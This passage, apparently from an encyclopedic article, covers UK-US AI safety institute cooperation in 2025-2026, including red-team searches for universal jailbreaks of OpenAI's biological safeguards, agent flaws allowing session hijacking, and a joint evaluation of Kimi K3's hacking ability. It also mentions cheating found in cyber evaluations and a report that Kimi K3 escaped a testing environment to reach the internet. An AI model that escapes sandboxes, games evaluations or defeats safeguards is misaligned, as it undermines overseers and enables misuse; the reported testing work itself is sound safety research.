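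By October 2026 the revival was still partial. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, traced the deadlock mainly to British online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. Trump had threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. Burnham's government was willing to discuss the tax, but Politico reported that it wanted a global replacement in place before giving it up. Companies had also abandoned some of the investments they announced alongside the deal.

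In September 2026 the two countries announced a separate partnership on military AI between the British Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes its subjects as autonomous systems and the protection of infrastructure. Neither safety institute is a named partner.

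### After the White House accord

The accord that American technology companies signed at the White House in late September 2026 did not settle the dispute over the deal. The signatories were Trump, Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the heads of Meta, Nvidia, Google and Anthropic. The companies promised internal checks, outside audits and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). These commitments are only morally binding, apply only to the companies and give the British institute no role.

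They also make CAISSI's role less certain. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies build their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. CAISSI has a part in the administration's voluntary testing framework, but the White House finalised it without disclosing the measures testers would use, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely American tests will match British ones.

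Contact between the two sides continued. On 12 October, Narayan said the British institute was working with the US government and developers to assess the newest models, The Indian Express reported. He did not name CAISSI. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute's position as delicate because it depends on good relations abroad while calls for regulation grow at home.

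Trump has given his new Super Intelligence Force 120 days, a deadline that falls in early 2027, to recommend how the federal government should respond to AI risks. Its remit includes standards, so CAISI's tasks may change again before work resumes on the technology deal's AI section.

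## Joint UK–US testing in 2025 and 2026

The British and American institutes published no joint evaluation for 19 months after their o1 report of December 2024. During that time both worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix security flaws, and the companies described the results in September 2025. The institutes' next joint report, published on 23 July 2026, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

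### Security testing with OpenAI and Anthropic

CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and found two previously unknown flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and to impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI's team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but found on further analysis that they did not. The team's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

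From May 2025, the British institute repeatedly tried to bypass OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first in prototypes and then in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out that summer. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across many requests. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, the company changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the classifiers that monitor conversations for dangerous content.

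OpenAI also reported the British testers' judgment that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account. The loss of the account is a prediction, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. The institute's own short statement on the collaboration includes neither the testers' judgment nor any figures.

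The institutes disclosed less about Anthropic. The AI Security Institute credited the company with giving it in-depth access, and NIST wrote that both companies had described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work. Neither institute listed the changes Anthropic made.

It is also unclear how much of this work was joint. NIST wrote that CAISI had completed its research and evaluations in partnership with the British institute, which praised "our successful collaboration with CAISI". OpenAI, however, described two separate projects with different subjects and timetables, and mentioned no task on which both teams worked. The institutes may have planned together or exchanged findings, but the published evidence suggests that they tested OpenAI's systems in parallel. That would fit Donelan's hope in 2024 that the partners would specialise. For Anthropic, the institutes did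 not explain who did what. Unlike in 2024, they also published no technical report with scores, so outsiders depend mainly on the companies' accounts.

### How the institutes tested Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which would let anyone run a copy. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is one of the largest open-weight models. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in blind tests preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding. It also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a general ranking of text models.

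The institutes published their assessment a week after the release and four days before the weights were due to be published. Once a developer publishes weights, it can no longer monitor users, strengthen the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published earlier that month, called the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

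The assessment covers only hacking. CAISI (2026) explains in the version on NIST's website that the institutes ran some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted. Most of the results come from two of those tests.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, or exploit. Its 41 tasks all use flaws found after 2023 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches. The highest stage, arbitrary code execution, gives the attacker control of the target.

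The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the British institute uses to see whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

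| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 | None reported | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two most capable |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American score on ExploitBench as 76.2%. The press also repeated the figure of 20 full successes, usually without mentioning that it is an average. Individual models may have done better or worse.

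Kimi K3 therefore performed better than GLM-5.2, which the institutes regarded as the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, but far worse than the best American models. It still completed one simulated network attack, and the institutes concluded that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. They added that the simulation has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms and contains a deliberate route to the target.

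They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. The institutes had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure the most those models could do. The public versions have these safeguards on, so an ordinary user cannot easily get the American performance in the table. For an attacker without special access, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

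### How reliable the result is

The institutes called their assessment preliminary and acknowledged that it used a small set of benchmarks. This limitation matters most for their estimate of overall hacking ability. The estimate places models on a common scale using a method inspired by item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

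The institutes placed the other models on this scale using many tasks from several areas of hacking, but they used only ExploitBench for Kimi K3, so they gave its estimate a wider margin of error. That margin may still be too narrow, because all 41 tasks involve the same piece of software, V8, and a model could be unusually weak at attacking V8 but better elsewhere.

Kimi K3 did not gain full control on any of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench's hardest stage, while the American models averaged 49%. Chance does not explain this gap. Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, since a model with that rate would fail all 41 tasks about one time in 20.

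The network attack results are less conclusive. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The strongest American model succeeded seven times. If the two models were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, or about 6% for the gap with the model that succeeded six times. The average number of steps completed supports the institutes' conclusion, although the steps are unequal. TechInformed points out that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

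Critics can also object that the set-up put Kimi K3 at a disadvantage. In its study of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which used the same simulated network and token limit as the Kimi K3 test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had "likely slightly" underestimated open-weight models because it had not adapted its methods to each one. A fixed limit disadvantages models that need more tokens to reach an answer, and the blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's published scores typically took many more tokens than similar tests of American models. AISI's own research on token limits supports the objection.

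A higher limit does not always help, however, as the Network's 2025 test of AI agents showed. The British and American institutes did not report how many of Kimi K3's attempts ended at the limit, which would show how serious the objection is. The limit could account for part of the gap in the network attack, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of any full successes on ExploitBench.

Cheating, by contrast, could raise the scores. Two days before the joint report, the British institute announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The joint report includes no figures on cheating, so readers cannot tell whether it raised any model's score.

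The institutes also did not name the American models behind the averages, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, so readers cannot work out how many months Kimi K3 was behind. Other estimates give a rough idea. AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind overall.

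AISI had planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on the two other Chinese models once the weights were public. The tests include 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security, which would have shown whether the model's weakness extended beyond V8. Moonshot has since released the weights, but AISI had not announced any results from these tests by 26 October.

### What officials and critics made of it

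When CAISI, working alone, evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a national victory. In a statement published by NIST, he declared that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Kimi K3 page has no ministerial quotation. The institutes reported that the model was "significantly below" the leaders, but they also described its complete network attack and the limits of their tests. The joint report may be more restrained because two governments had to agree on its wording.

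Readers still drew different lessons from it. Shen wrote that the findings challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with China, focused on the safeguards. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) asked how the Commerce Department would respond and noted that Kimi K3 had escaped from another group's testing environment that month and reached the open internet. Both readings can be right, since a model can be well behind the best models and still be dangerous if nothing stops it from attempting an attack.

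The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on ExploitBench. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about hacking. But the institutes did not study how Moonshot trained the model, and a narrow test or an unsuitable set-up could produce the same pattern.

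### How the work changed after 2024

In 2024 the institutes tested unreleased American models with the developers' consent. Kimi K3 was already on sale, so the institutes needed no early-access agreement or permission to compare results, and they could publish quickly. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, contrasts this with CAISI's test of DeepSeek-R1, which was run within a week of the model's release but went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. How quickly a report appears therefore seems to depend at least as much on political will as on the testing.

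The subject matter also became narrower. The 2024 reports covered biology, software and AI development as well as hacking, and the Sonnet report also covered safeguards. For Kimi K3, the institutes measured hacking alone and commented on safeguards only where they affected it. Working alone, CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics (CAISI). The time available and the hosting problem may explain the difference.

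CAISI had also tested Chinese models for censorship and propaganda, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings, and the joint report contains none. The British institute has no similar task, so hacking was a natural subject for a joint report.

In 2024 the institutes identified which of them had run each test. In 2026 they wrote jointly as "UK AISI / CAISI" and did not say which institute had done which work. The network simulation is British, and the comparison of American and Chinese models over time appears to follow CAISI's earlier reports. The joint text suggests closer cooperation, but makes it harder to see whether either institute checked the other's results.

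Kimi K3 was also the first Chinese model to receive a separate assessment from the British institute, according to an essay in Just Security. The essay recommends that the US and its close partners make joint assessments permanent, arguing that Beijing would then find it harder to dismiss restrictions on Chinese models as American protectionism. It also calls for the US to "go on offense" against China's AI developers. If Washington used joint findings for that purpose, the British institute could become associated with a trade policy that its own government had not chosen.

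### Tests of American models since 2025

Both institutes continued to test unreleased American models in 2026. In May, a spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The British institute had early access to several models. Under its own name, it published evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring and of GPT-6 Astra in September.

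The two institutes probably examined some of the same models before release, but they have not published a joint report on an American model since o1. It is unclear whether they ran joint tests in private. They may have compared results without announcing it, as they apparently did with some exercises in 2024.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that joint tests stopped, because the administration had restricted what CAISI could publish. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented an executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation a web page section about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency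 we need*). The Kimi K3 report came out despite the pause, so officials exempted either Chinese models generally or this one alone.

By September the White House reportedly wanted American tests to come first. According to Kelly, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked for models to be held back from the British institute. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. A senior American official called this order of testing "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Both institutes could still test a model under such a policy, but the British might start only after the Americans had finished, leaving little time to work together before a release.

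The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That removed an obstacle to joint tests but did not commit either institute to running any.

### Since the Kimi K3 report

The two institutes appear to have published no further joint evaluations since July 2026. The British institute's posts up to 26 October include its work on GPT-6 Astra, an investigation of an incident during its own cyber testing and studies of AI tools for biology, but nothing new with its American partner. The American centre, by then called CAISSI, worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale released it in October after testing about 30 models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes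 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The joint findings on Kimi K3 are already a less useful guide to the current state of Chinese AI. By late November, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro led Chinese models on a widely used index of general ability, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported estimates that Chinese developers could fall as much as nine months behind Western rivals. The two institutes do not appear to have published a joint assessment of K3.1 Pro.
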